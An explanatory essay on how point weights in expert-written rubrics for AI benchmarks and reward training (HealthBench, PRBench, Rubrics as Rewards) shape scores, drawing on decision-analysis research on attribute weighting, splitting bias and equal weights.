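# Point weights in expert-written AI rubrics and the professional priorities they encode

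## How a point-weighted rubric scores an answer

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging one answer or one kind of answer. Rubrics come from educational measurement, where examiners use them to turn their private sense of quality into explicit standards. Developers of language models use them for questions that no program can mark as simply right or wrong, such as what to tell someone with chest pain or a disputed contract.

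Specialists such as doctors, lawyers and financial analysts write many of these rubrics. Each criterion is a statement that an answer either meets or does not meet. The rubric author gives it a weight in points, positive for a merit and negative for a fault. A language model, called the judge model, then decides which criteria an answer meets, and the points for those criteria add up to a score. Companies publish these scores as benchmark results and can also use them as a reward, the single number that training pushes a model to increase.

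*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three kinds of rubric. A holistic rubric yields one overall mark, an analytic rubric yields a separate mark for each dimension of quality, and an atomic rubric makes every criterion a minimal yes-or-no proposition. With an atomic rubric, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, not to what degree, which makes the judge's task easier and its decisions easier to audit. Someone still has to decide how much each criterion matters, and an atomic rubric expresses that decision almost entirely through its points.

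Most people would agree that some criteria should carry more points than others. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, an early account of training on rubrics, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) hold that factual correctness must outweigh stylistic clarity, and they list the relative importance of criteria among the four things a good rubric needs. In their main experiments, a language model labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers set the weights for these labels by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. Human rubric writers sometimes also choose a label before a number. For PRBench, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, they first choose a severity level, such as "critically important", and then the number.

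A point-weighted rubric usually scores an answer by addition, however the weights were chosen. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the general form as a weighted sum, which multiplies each criterion's weight by the answer's result on that criterion and adds the products. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes summing the points of satisfied criteria as a common approach and proposes a replacement for it.

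### HealthBench and its scoring rule

OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health, in May 2025. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most widely used health benchmark and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reported results on it in their model documentation. Language models generated most of the conversations, but physicians wrote the rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 262 physicians, 48,562 criteria and a median of 11 criteria per conversation. The physicians came from 60 countries (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025) and contributed over 11 months (*Health-SCORE*, 2026).

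*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Of the 41,180 criteria applied, 28,962 described content that an answer should include and 12,218 described content that it should avoid. Physicians had written 35,028 of the 41,180 for individual conversations, and the rest were consensus criteria that recur across many conversations. Each answer had between 2 and 48 criteria.

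Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, set out the arithmetic in full. Each weight lies between −10 and +10 and cannot be zero. The judge returns a yes or a no for every criterion, and then:

score of an answer = (points of all criteria met, positive and negative) ÷ (sum of the positive points)

The denominator is the highest total possible for that conversation, so an answer that meets every merit and commits no listed fault scores 1. A model's overall result is the average over conversations, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Each conversation counts equally, however many criteria its rubric contains. The effect of a point on the score therefore varies between conversations. For example, 8 points make up a third of the score where the merits add up to 24, but a tenth where they add up to 80.

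A single answer can fall below zero. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, who were testing their own company's clinical assistant, print a case of this sort. A clinician writes that a haemophilia patient has a large joint bleed and that the patient's blood pressure keeps dropping despite replacement of the missing clotting factor. The criteria they show are these:

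- tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences, +10
- fails to direct the user to emergency help, −10
- mentions fluid resuscitation, +7
- recommends factor replacement and gives specific dosing, +8

The assistant mentioned fluids, discussed factor replacement without stating a dose, and never said to call for help. It gained 7 points and lost 10, for a score of −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12, on these four criteria alone. An opening line telling the clinician to call the rapid response team would have raised the score by 20 points to 17, because the rubric awards points for giving that advice and deducts points for omitting it.

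Papers differ on when to clip a negative score, meaning raise it to zero. Ravichandran and colleagues give pseudocode that clips each answer's score before averaging. Shi and colleagues clip only the average, so a dangerous answer with a negative score lowers the model's result more than a zero would. With the haemophilia answer at −0.12 and a second answer at 0.60, the model's result is 0.30 when each answer is clipped and 0.24 when only the average is. Clipping only the average appears to be the official method. Flathers and colleagues, who ran OpenAI's own scoring code, clip the average, and their rerun of the model GPT-4.1 on the 1,000 hardest conversations gave 0.157 against a published 0.16.

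The judge grades one criterion per request. Under OpenAI's instructions, which Flathers and colleagues reprint, it should mark the criterion as met only if the response satisfies every part of it, with an exception for examples that follow words like "such as" or "including". This is why the haemophilia answer earned nothing for its discussion of factor replacement. If the author had split the 8 points into 3 for recommending replacement and 5 for stating a dose, the same answer would have earned 3. So authors set priorities partly through how they divide content into criteria.

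Criteria with negative points need careful wording. In HealthBench, the judge reports whether the fault is present, so a concise answer gets a "no" on "Is overly verbose" and loses no points. Gunjal and colleagues instead word a pitfall as something to avoid ("The response avoids misinformation") and give it a positive weight. Either convention works, but combining the wording of one with the sign of the other reverses the scoring. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample rubric for a chest-pain question in which "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions" carries −2 points. Applied literally, this criterion takes two points from every answer that avoids unsafe instructions. The sample only illustrates the paper's data format, but it shows how easy this mistake is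 to make.

The judge's yes-or-no verdicts are fairly trustworthy for ranking models. Flathers and colleagues had three judge models from different companies grade the same answers from 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations, and the three rankings were nearly identical. The judges differed in strictness, though. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored answers 0.077 above the overall mean and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them 0.045 below it, a wide gap given that the top five models were within 0.017 of one another. OpenAI also released 60,896 grades by physicians, so anyone can compare a judge with doctors on the consensus criteria. These comparisons test only the verdicts, so they would not reveal badly chosen point weights even if a judge agreed with physicians on every criterion.

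### A worked example

The rubric below is an invented example for scoring answers to a user who asks, "May I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablet?" It lists five merits and one fault, with point values similar in size to those in HealthBench. The first column of weights might come from an author who worries most about what a patient could miss, and the second from one who worries that patients stop reading.

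| Criterion | First weights | Second weights | Long answer | Short answer | Complete answer with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the risk of taking the two together | +8 | +8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Lists urgent warning signs | +6 | +2 | yes | no | yes |
| Names an alternative painkiller | +5 | +5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Explains the mechanism | +3 | +1 | yes | no | yes |
| Is short and plain | +2 | +8 | no | yes | yes |
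| Tells the user to stop the prescribed drug | −8 | −8 | no | no | yes |
| **Score with first weights** | | | 22/24 | 15/24 | 16/24 |
| **Score with second weights** | | | 16/24 | 21/24 | 16/24 |

The long answer scores higher under the first weights, 0.92 to 0.63, but the short answer scores higher under the second, 0.88 to 0.67. The wording of the criteria, the judge's verdicts and the total of 24 positive points are the same in both cases. Both answers earn the 13 points for naming the risk and an alternative, so the order depends only on whether warning signs and mechanism together are worth more than brevity, and a reasonable clinician could defend either view.

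The score in the last column is harder to defend. This answer has all five merits, but it also tells the user to stop taking a prescribed drug. With the first weights it scores 16/24, which beats the short, safe answer at 15/24. Zheng and colleagues describe HealthBench's rule as compensatory, meaning that points gained on one criterion can make up for failure on another, and an answer doesn't have to reach any minimum. Threshold scoring, by contrast, gives no credit until an answer meets a required criterion or a minimum number of criteria. A rubric author could raise the penalty to −10, the limit of the scale. The faulty answer would then score 14/24, just below the short one but still more than half of the available credit.

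In training, these comparisons determine what a model learns to write. In a common method, group relative policy optimization, the model writes several answers to one prompt (six in the experiments of Ahmadi and colleagues, sixteen in those of Gunjal and colleagues). The judge checks each answer against the rubric, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward, in the simplest case the weighted score itself. The program then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Training makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. With the first weights, the three ibuprofen answers average about 17.7 out of 24, so training on them as a group would push the model towards the long answer and away from the other two, more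 strongly from the short, safe answer than from the one that tells the user to stop the drug. The points affect the reward directly. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) contains a derivation in which missing a required element changes the reward by exactly that criterion's weighted contribution.

The arithmetic works with either set of weights, so it can't justify choosing one over the other. An emergency physician, a family doctor and a patient might each assign different weights, so it matters whose priorities the points reflect. It also matters how much two authors with the same training would disagree if they weighted the same criteria independently, and whether anyone checks a weight against a panel's judgment, or against what happens to people who follow the advice, before it is used in a benchmark or a training run.

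## What weights mean in an additive score

In an additive score, the ratio between two weights determines how much of one merit makes up for the lack of another. In the ibuprofen rubric, the first author gave 8 points for naming the risk and 2 for being short and plain, so an answer that leaves out the risk must meet four other 2-point criteria to make up for it. The second author gave 8 points to each, so being short and plain fully makes up for leaving out the risk. Only the ratios affect the score, since doubling every weight also doubles the highest possible total.

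The weights in an additive score determine how much of one attribute makes up for a given amount of another, but that rate also depends on the range over which each attribute is scored. *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement* (Newman, 1976) describes a points system that the Automobile Club of Southern California devised in the 1970s for rating cars. A car's fuel economy in the city earned from 0 points at 10 miles per gallon to 10 points at 18, and its turning circle earned from 0 points at 44 feet to 3 points at 35. A turning circle nine feet smaller therefore added as many points as an extra 2.4 miles per gallon. If the club had scored fuel economy from 10 to 26 miles per gallon and kept the 10-point maximum, each extra mile per gallon would have earned half as much, even if the club considered fuel economy just as important. To keep the original rate, the club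 would have had to raise the weight on fuel economy to 20 points.

A basic rule among decision analysts, who study choices between options with competing merits, is that the wider the range from worst to best on a merit, the larger its weight has to be. People follow this rule poorly. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that subjects adjusted the weights less than the theory requires. The shortfall was larger when subjects stated ratios of importance directly than when the researchers inferred the weights by regression. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking for weights and found that direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range as the rule requires.

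Even a yes-or-no criterion has this problem, because its wording affects how much better an answer is for meeting it. "Lists at least one urgent warning sign" and "lists all five urgent warning signs" cover the same topic, but a patient gains different amounts from answers that meet them. Answers can also fail a criterion to different degrees. One that fails "is short and plain" might run to 250 words or to 900, and brevity is a bigger improvement over the 900-word answer. Someone who picks a severity level before a number, as in PRBench, may well be rating the importance of the topic rather than the difference between meeting the criterion and failing it.

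Swing weighting bases each weight on how much an answer improves when a criterion goes from unmet to met. The author imagines an answer that meets none of the criteria and decides which one to repair first. That improvement, or swing, gets 100. The author rates every other swing against it, so a repair worth a quarter as much gets 25, and then rescales the numbers to the range the rubric uses. For the ibuprofen question, the first author might repair the missing risk first and rate brevity at 25, which gives the weights of 8 and 2. The author still decides what to value, but has to picture each criterion both unmet and met before choosing a number.

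Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed formal methods for working out a person's trade-offs, but careful elicitation takes time. Newman cites a case in which Keeney needed eight hours to work out one person's trade-offs among eleven attributes of energy policy, including fatalities, pollution and land use. A typical HealthBench rubric has as many criteria, and the benchmark contains thousands of rubrics. Yes-or-no criteria would go faster because they have no intermediate levels to value, but full elicitation for every rubric still looks impractical.

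Adding up points also assumes that each swing is worth the same whatever else the answer contains. Newman's general formula has an extra term for interactions between merits, which the simple additive method leaves out on the grounds that most practical problems don't need it. Medical advice sometimes does need it, because a precise dose is valuable if the drug is right and dangerous if it isn't. A rubric with separate criteria for the drug and the dose awards the dose points even when the drug is wrong, unless the dose criterion explicitly requires the right drug.

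### Effective weight

The points determine what an answer gains by meeting a criterion. How much the criterion affects the ranking of answers is a separate matter, because a criterion that every answer meets can't separate one from another. This influence is the criterion's effective weight, and for a yes-or-no criterion the starting point is a short calculation. Suppose that a share p of the answers meets a criterion worth w points. The criterion then adds w to that share of the scores and nothing to the rest. The variance of its contribution is w² × p(1 − p), and the square root of the variance, the standard deviation, measures the spread:

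spread = w × √(p(1 − p))

If a share p of answers meet a criterion worth w points, the spread (standard deviation) of the points it gives is w√(p(1 − p)). For a fault, w is the size of the penalty. The square root peaks at 0.5, when half the answers meet the criterion, and falls to zero when all or none do. A +4 criterion that half the answers meet therefore does more to spread out the scores than a +10 criterion that 98% meet, because its spread is 2.0 rather than 1.4.

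A large weight on a criterion that most answers meet can be reasonable. Two answers drawn at random differ on the +10 criterion about 4% of the time and on the +4 criterion half the time, but when they differ on the +10 criterion, the 10-point gap will often decide which scores higher. A clinician would want roughly that for a rare and dangerous omission. But if nearly every model gives the emergency advice, the ranking depends mostly on other things, so large weights on that advice don't show that a benchmark mostly measures safety.

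Pass rates depend on the answers, so effective weights can change while the rubric stays the same. If models improve until 98% of answers meet the +4 criterion, its spread drops from 2.0 to 0.56. A stricter judge model also changes pass rates and therefore effective weights. In training, a criterion that every answer in a group meets has no influence, since it raises every reward equally.

Correlation between criteria also complicates what a weight means, because an answer that meets one criterion may be more or less likely to meet another. In the ibuprofen rubric, for example, suppose that half the answers are short, and that 80% of the long answers list the warning signs but only 20% of the short ones do. Under the first author's weights, a short answer gains 2 points for brevity but loses an average of 3.6 points on warning signs, because it is 60 percentage points less likely to earn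 the 6 points for listing them. Short answers therefore score an average of 1.6 points lower than long ones on these two criteria, even though the rubric awards points for brevity. They would come out ahead only if the author gave brevity more than 3.6 points.

Criteria that reward content tend to reinforce one another, because a long answer is likely to meet several at once. They also made up most of the HealthBench criteria in the study of Google's search summaries. A single criterion for brevity therefore often competes with several that favour length, and comparing its points with those of any one of them understates how much the total score favours length.

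### Splitting a criterion

A topic's weight also depends on how many criteria cover it. Suppose an author replaces a 6-point criterion for warning signs with three criteria, one each for chest pain, swelling and black stools. None of the three seems to deserve the full 6 points, so the author gives each 4. The topic now carries 12 points, which doubles its exchange rate against every other criterion. If the rubric originally had 24 positive points, the topic's share of the maximum score rises from 25% to 40%.

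Splitting the criterion changes the ranking most when answers tend to meet the three new criteria together. With a pass rate of one half, the original criterion had a spread of 3 points. If answers list either all three signs or none, the new criteria have a combined spread of 6. If answers meet the criteria independently, the combined spread is about 3.5, because a gain on one often offsets a loss on another.

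People make this kind of error in experiments. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked subjects to weight three objectives, spelled out in three, four, five or six attributes. Subjects gave significantly more weight to the parts described in more detail. The bias appeared with several ways of eliciting weights, but was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from judgments of whole options.

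Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, model the error by assuming that people start by dividing the weight equally among the attributes in front of them, then adjust towards their real preferences, but not far enough. Suppose an author cares equally about two topics but has written three criteria for one and one for the other. Equal points per criterion would give the first topic 75% of the total. If the author corrects only half of the excess, that topic still gets 62.5%.

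Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with rubric authors, but atomic rubrics could easily produce the same bias, because some content is easier to split into yes-or-no statements. Drug interactions, doses and warning signs readily become lists of criteria, while tone and clarity usually remain one criterion each. An author who wants to control the balance can first divide the points among topics and then divide each topic's points among its criteria, so that adding a criterion doesn't add points to the topic.

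### The case for equal weights

Although ranges, pass rates, correlations and splitting all make good weights hard to choose, a long line of work in psychology suggests that the choice often hardly matters. It goes back to Samuel Wilks's 1938 paper *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (*Psychometrika*), which compared two sums of the same k variables with different weights. In Newman's summary, the average correlation between two such sums is below 1 by only an amount on the order of 1/k, and it approaches 1 faster the more strongly the variables correlate with one another. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) concludes that two sets of weights usually put the candidates in nearly the same order.

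The best-known evidence comes from "Linear Models in Decision Making", a 1974 paper by Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan in *Psychological Bulletin*. Dawes (1979) describes the results again in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. In one of their five examples, students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. Their predictions correlated 0.33 with the real grades. Dawes and Corrigan then generated 10,000 formulas that gave each measure the right sign but a random weight, and the predictions from these formulas had an average correlation of 0.51. Equal weights gave 0.60. The best possible weights for those 90 students gave 0.69, but weights fitted to one set of students and tested on another gave only 0.57, slightly worse than equal weights.

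Dawes concluded that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining it. For rubrics, that would mean trusting a doctor's choice of criteria more than the doctor's points. Dawes also explained that fitted weights disappoint because they need about 15 or 20 cases per variable before they beat equal weights on new data. Rubric weights don't have that weakness, since rubric writers choose them by judgment. But they aren't based on a measured outcome either, so the question for rubrics is how closely two weighted sums agree, which Wilks asked.

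In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind*, Wainer (1976) estimated how much predictive accuracy is lost when equal weights replace the best ones. Wainer took k uncorrelated variables, rescaled to the same spread, whose best weights were uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, and replaced every weight with 0.5. He put the expected loss at less than k/96 of the variance in the outcome, or about 2% for two variables. The correct figure is twice as large, because averaging the squared error over the interval gives 1/48 per variable, but a loss of about 4% is still small.

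Rozeboom (1979) raised a more serious objection in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*. When the variables are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the squares of their best weights can't add up to more than 1, the total variance of the outcome. Four weights that average 0.5 already reach that limit. Wainer's premises can therefore hold for at most three variables, and the theorem as stated does not cover a rubric with a dozen criteria.

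Rozeboom's own result is more useful here, because it applies to any number of criteria. It estimates the squared correlation between a weighted sum and an equally weighted one:

agreement ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + u(1 − α))

Here u measures how uneven the weights are, as their variance divided by the square of their mean, and α is test theory's standard measure of internal consistency. α is zero when the criteria are uncorrelated and rises towards 1 as they become more numerous or more strongly correlated. For the ibuprofen rubric, with the fault rewritten as 8 points for avoiding it, u is 0.18 under the first author's weights and 0.30 under the second's. If the criteria are uncorrelated and have equal spread, agreement with equal weights is 0.84 for the first author and 0.77 for the second. For twelve criteria with an average correlation of 0.2 and weights as uneven as the second author's, agreement rises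 to 0.93.

On these assumptions, the fine detail of a 20-point scale adds little. Rozeboom thinks second-digit precision in weights is generally not worth the effort, and the choice between +7 and +8 probably matters little. The choice between +2 and +8 matters more. Even so, if all six criteria are uncorrelated and have equal spread, the two ibuprofen authors' scores correlate at 0.87. They still put the long and short answers in opposite orders, because a high correlation over all answers doesn't guarantee agreement about a particular pair.

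### Whether rubrics meet the conditions

Wainer's recipe for equal weights requires that each variable point in a known direction, that all variables be on a common scale, and that no two be negatively correlated.

Rubrics easily meet the first requirement, since the expert who writes a criterion knows whether it describes a merit or a fault. Negative points are not a problem in themselves, because taking 8 points from answers that contain a fault gives the same ranking as adding 8 points to answers that avoid it. An analyst can therefore restate each fault as the merit of avoiding it before comparing weights.

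The common scale is more of a problem. These theorems assign equal weights to variables that have already been rescaled to the same spread, and Dawes calls equal weighting of incomparable variables nonsensical without that step. Giving every criterion in a rubric one point doesn't rescale them. A criterion that half the answers meet would have a spread of 0.5 and one that 98% meet a spread of 0.14, so the second would need about 3.6 points to match the first. Equal points therefore produce unequal effective weights, with more weight on criteria of middling difficulty.

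Weights matter most when merits compete. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that real decisions almost always involve negative correlations between merits, because getting more of one good thing usually means getting less of another. A cheap commute, for example, is rarely a fast one. Negative correlations also appear after the decision-maker removes every option that another option equals or beats on all counts. A graduate school can prefer an applicant with high test scores and high grades to one with neither without using weights, but it needs weights to choose between an applicant with only high scores and one with only high grades. Among applicants like these last two, scores and grades correlate negatively.

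McClelland's formula for two merits shows how quickly agreement breaks down. In the table below, equal weights replace true weights of three to one.

| Correlation between the two merits | Correlation between the two scores | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.96 | 92% |
| 0 | 0.89 | 80% |
| −0.5 | 0.76 | 57% |
| −0.93 | 0.35 | 12% |

The last row shows what McClelland considers a moderate trade-off. At that level, someone whose larger weight exceeds 0.58 out of 1 would do better to ignore the lesser merit than to weight the two equally. McClelland assumes the decision-maker has already removed every inferior option, which makes these figures a severe test of equal weighting. Stillwell and Edwards also found that removing inferior options breaks the conditions of Wainer's theorem and makes the choice of weights matter.

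A rubric with a dozen criteria can behave much like one with only two. The criteria that reward content form one group, and those that reward restraint, such as brevity, plain language and the avoidance of faults, form another. An answer that adds material meets more of the content criteria, but it also becomes longer and has more chances to include something wrong. The two ibuprofen authors disagree mainly about how much weight each group deserves, and having many criteria doesn't protect the scores from that kind of disagreement. If they had instead disagreed about which of two drug interactions deserved more points, and the same answers tended to mention both, the scores would barely have changed.

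How much the weights matter depends on the answers being compared. A strong model probably does better than a weak one on most criteria, so almost any positive weights should rank it first. The weights should matter more when one model answers the same prompt several times, because some answers are more likely to be detailed and others brief. They should also matter more among leading models with nearly identical scores, such as the top five on HealthBench's mental-health conversations.

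Equal weights can still be a sensible compromise when people can't agree. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in 1974 over new ammunition for the police. The police wanted bullets that would stop an attacker, their opponents wanted fewer serious injuries, and the two sides couldn't agree on how much each aim should count. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman proposed equal weights and found a bullet that beat the existing one on both aims, and the city council accepted it. Dawes counts this as a success for equal weights, but McClelland uses the same data to illustrate a trade-off, since scores on the two aims correlated at −0.98 across the bullets. Both readings are defensible, because the chosen bullet improved on the old one whatever the weights, but there were seven other bullets that no alternative beat on both aims, and one of them could have scored highest under different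 weights.

Newman's analysis of the car ratings is closer to a rubric, with eleven merits, weights from 3 to 20 points and a maximum of 88. The Automobile Club had already excluded cars that fell below its minimum standards, which left 24. Some of the merits conflicted, since a lighter car saves fuel but tends to have a rougher ride and less room. Newman scored the cars under three weighting schemes, and each put a different car first. Newman knew of no theory for choosing among them.

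## What rubric authors are told to value

Lawyers and doctors have no theory for deciding how many points a criterion deserves, so rubric authors work from written instructions. Before any specialist writes a criterion, the project's designers decide how many levels of importance there will be, what belongs at each level and how many points it carries. Some of the priorities in a finished rubric therefore come from the designers, and reading the instructions helps to distinguish these from the specialist's own.

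### PRBench's severity levels

The data company Scale AI recruited 182 professionals to write PRBench, a benchmark of 600 financial and 500 legal tasks. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lawyers all held a JD, the American law degree, or a foreign equivalent. The finance experts needed a master's degree, the CFA qualification for investment analysts, or at least six years' experience. Together they wrote 19,356 criteria, between 10 and 30 per task.

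For each criterion, the author chose one of six severity levels, then a whole number from that level's band. The range (−10 to +10, excluding zero) and the scoring formula are the same as HealthBench's.

| Severity level | Points | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | Content without which the answer fails to address the question |
| Important | +4 to +7 | Added depth, accuracy or completeness that an acceptable answer could lack |
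| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | Optional details that improve clarity or precision |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | Minor issues and irrelevant tangents |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | Significant errors or omissions, such as incorrect facts, in an answer that is still generally valid |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | Severe errors that make the answer invalid, harmful or unethical |

The definition of the top level describes a threshold, but the formula doesn't apply one. One sample rubric in the paper concerns a bank that must keep its liquidity ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock. The rubric has 17 criteria worth 124 points in total, including four critically important ones worth 10 points each. An answer that misses all four and meets the other 13 should fail by the definition, yet it scores 84/124, or 0.68, which is higher than the best model's average of 0.51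 on the study's finance tasks.

The bands also set the penalty for a mistake relative to an omission. An answer that remains generally valid loses 4 to 7 points for an incorrect fact, while one that leaves out critically important content loses 8 to 10. Only an error that ruins the answer carries as large a penalty as the worst omission. PRBench forbids redundant criteria so that an answer doesn't lose points twice for one mistake. The HealthBench rubric for the haemophilia patient, which counted the call for help twice, would have broken that rule.

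Clarity appears by name only in the definition of "slightly important." An author could still rate a brevity criterion "critically important," but the definitions discourage it. To justify that rating, the second ibuprofen author, who gave "is short and plain" 8 points, would have to argue that a long answer fails to address the question at all.

Akyürek and colleagues expect that having rubric authors choose a level before a number will reduce noise and inconsistency, but they report no comparison with authors who chose a number directly. The method does limit some disagreements, since two authors who pick the same level can differ by at most three points. The level definitions also direct authors to consider what happens to the answer when it fails a criterion. This is closer to swing weighting than the level names suggest, provided authors read the definitions.

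Lawyers used the weights at both ends of the scale more often than the finance authors did. Both groups had the same weight levels and definitions, so the difference presumably comes from the authors or the kinds of questions they wrote.

### Separate categories for law and finance

PRBench's authors also worked with a list of categories, which the designers had drawn up with experts from each field. Four categories apply to both fields:

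- handling uncertainty, such as stating assumptions or asking for missing facts
- practical utility, such as next steps and checklists
- supplemental insight, meaning relevant information beyond the main question
- instruction following, which includes suiting the answer to an expert or a layperson

Finance adds three more. Financial accuracy covers correct figures and accounting principles. Process transparency and auditability requires formulas, reasoning steps and sources, so that another professional can reproduce or challenge the work. Risk and regulatory disclosure covers the compliance risks of what the user wants to do.

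For law, rubric authors are also told to value legal accuracy, application of the law to the facts, procedural correctness, and risk and ethical disclosure. Disclosure includes disclaimers where necessary and respect for the rules against practising law without a licence. Much of this guidance resembles the duties of the two professions. For example, auditors have to be able to retrace a calculation, and a lawyer who misses a filing deadline may lose a good case.

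Neither list has a category for tone, brevity or plain language. The closest is instruction following, which mentions the user's expertise. The omission matters more in law, where 47% of the questions come from users without expertise, than in finance, where 26% do. Akyürek and colleagues plot answer length against the scores but don't include it in them. Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned similar scores in finance, although Kimi's answers were substantially shorter.

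A category carries no points of its own, but it can affect the balance of a rubric by suggesting what to write criteria about. In the liquidity rubric, 11 of the 17 criteria fall under practical utility and carry 75 of the 124 points. The only criterion for financial accuracy is rated critically important and worth 10 points, so practical utility counts for more than seven times as much in the total.

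### What the 93.9% agreement covered

After the rubrics were complete, subject experts who had not written the tasks marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" and gave a short reason. They agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. If that rate holds for all 19,356 criteria, they disagreed with about 1,180, or roughly one per task.

As described, this check covered the criteria but not their weights. In the appendix, Akyürek and colleagues define agreement as judging a criterion to be well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task, and they don't mention points. Their sample legal rubric, for example, awards 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a federal appeals case about the right to film the police. A reviewer who thought the citation was worth only 3 points would have had no reason to mark "disagree", because the criterion would still be accurate and relevant.

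The project's other quality controls also focus on the criteria. A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and may well have changed some weights. But the written standards require only that criteria be correct, cover the answer without overlap, test one thing at a time, allow an objective verdict and contain all the information a judge needs. In a separate test on 101 tasks, which did not examine the weights, two experts decided which criteria each answer met. Their agreement was 0.589 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

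### The prompt and the training weights in *Rubrics as Rewards*

Gunjal and colleagues had a language model, rather than specialists, write their main training rubrics from a reference answer to each question. For medical questions, they prompted the model to write 7 to 20 criteria, each with a label and a number of points. In training, however, they discarded the points and used their own fixed weight for each label.

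| Label | What the prompt places there | Points in the prompt | Same points divided by 5 | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Critical facts, safety checks | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Important | Key reasoning, completeness, clarity | 3 to 4 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Optional | Style, extra depth | 1 to 2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | Common mistakes and omissions | −1 or −2 | 0.2 to 0.4 (size of penalty) | 0.9 |

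The training weights for the three kinds of merit exactly match the midpoints of the prompt's bands, but pitfalls, which the prompt weights the same as points of style, count almost as much as essential facts in training. Pitfalls make up 13% of the roughly 155,000 criteria in the medical dataset. They carry about 16% of the dataset's total weight under the training weights, compared with about 6% if every criterion were weighted at the midpoint of its band in the prompt.

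One published medical rubric shows the change. Its question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq to avoid overcorrecting. The rubric has six merits worth 22 points in total and one pitfall worth −1, for giving only the full calculated amount without mentioning the risks of overcorrection. With the training weights, that pitfall accounts for 0.9 of a possible reward of 5.3, or 17%.

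An answer that recommended the full 780 mEq at once would incur the pitfall penalty, miss 5 points for the safe dose, and probably miss another 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit. Errors often lower a score mostly by ruling out merits. A small penalty is therefore less of a problem when the rubric also rewards the correct alternative than when an answer can make the error and still earn every merit, as in the ibuprofen example.

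An answer should earn the 0.9 for a pitfall by avoiding the fault, but Gunjal and colleagues tell the model to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", wording that describes the fault. The bicarbonate pitfall begins "Does not mention the risks", so unless someone reworded it before training, an answer would have earned 0.9 by leaving the warning out.

Only one version of the reward used these numbers. In the version that gave the best results overall, the judge model read the whole list of criteria and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. It had instructions to consider all the criteria together but no guidance on how to weigh essential criteria against optional ones. Another version used the same four equally weighted criteria for every question: correctness, completeness, concision and practical usefulness. Concision therefore made up a quarter of that reward,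 whereas in the prompt for the question-specific rubrics it is "optional" and worth at most 2 points, compared with 5 for an essential fact.

### Brevity and errors on different scales

Other projects have made different choices. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), another Scale AI project, uses a scale from −5 to +5 to judge long research reports. Weights of 4 or 5 in either direction mark mandatory criteria, and smaller weights mark optional ones. Communication quality, which includes clarity and tone, is one of the six categories of criteria. The rubric writers had strong science or engineering backgrounds but were not specialists in each topic.

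In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked 38 professionals to rate criteria for business and scientific reports as critical, major, minor or additional. The NVIDIA researchers then assigned these levels 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. *ResearcherBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions about AI research, assigns 3 points to content at the core of the question, 2 to supporting depth and 1 to nice-to-have extras.

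| Scheme | Most for a merit | Most for a fault | Who chooses the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | +10 | −10 | Specialist, within the band for the level |
| ResearchRubrics | +5 | −5 | Rubric author |
| Rubrics as Rewards, prompt | +5 | −2 | Language model, within the band for the label |
| Rubrics as Rewards, training | 1.0 | 0.9, earned by avoiding it | Researchers, one number per label |
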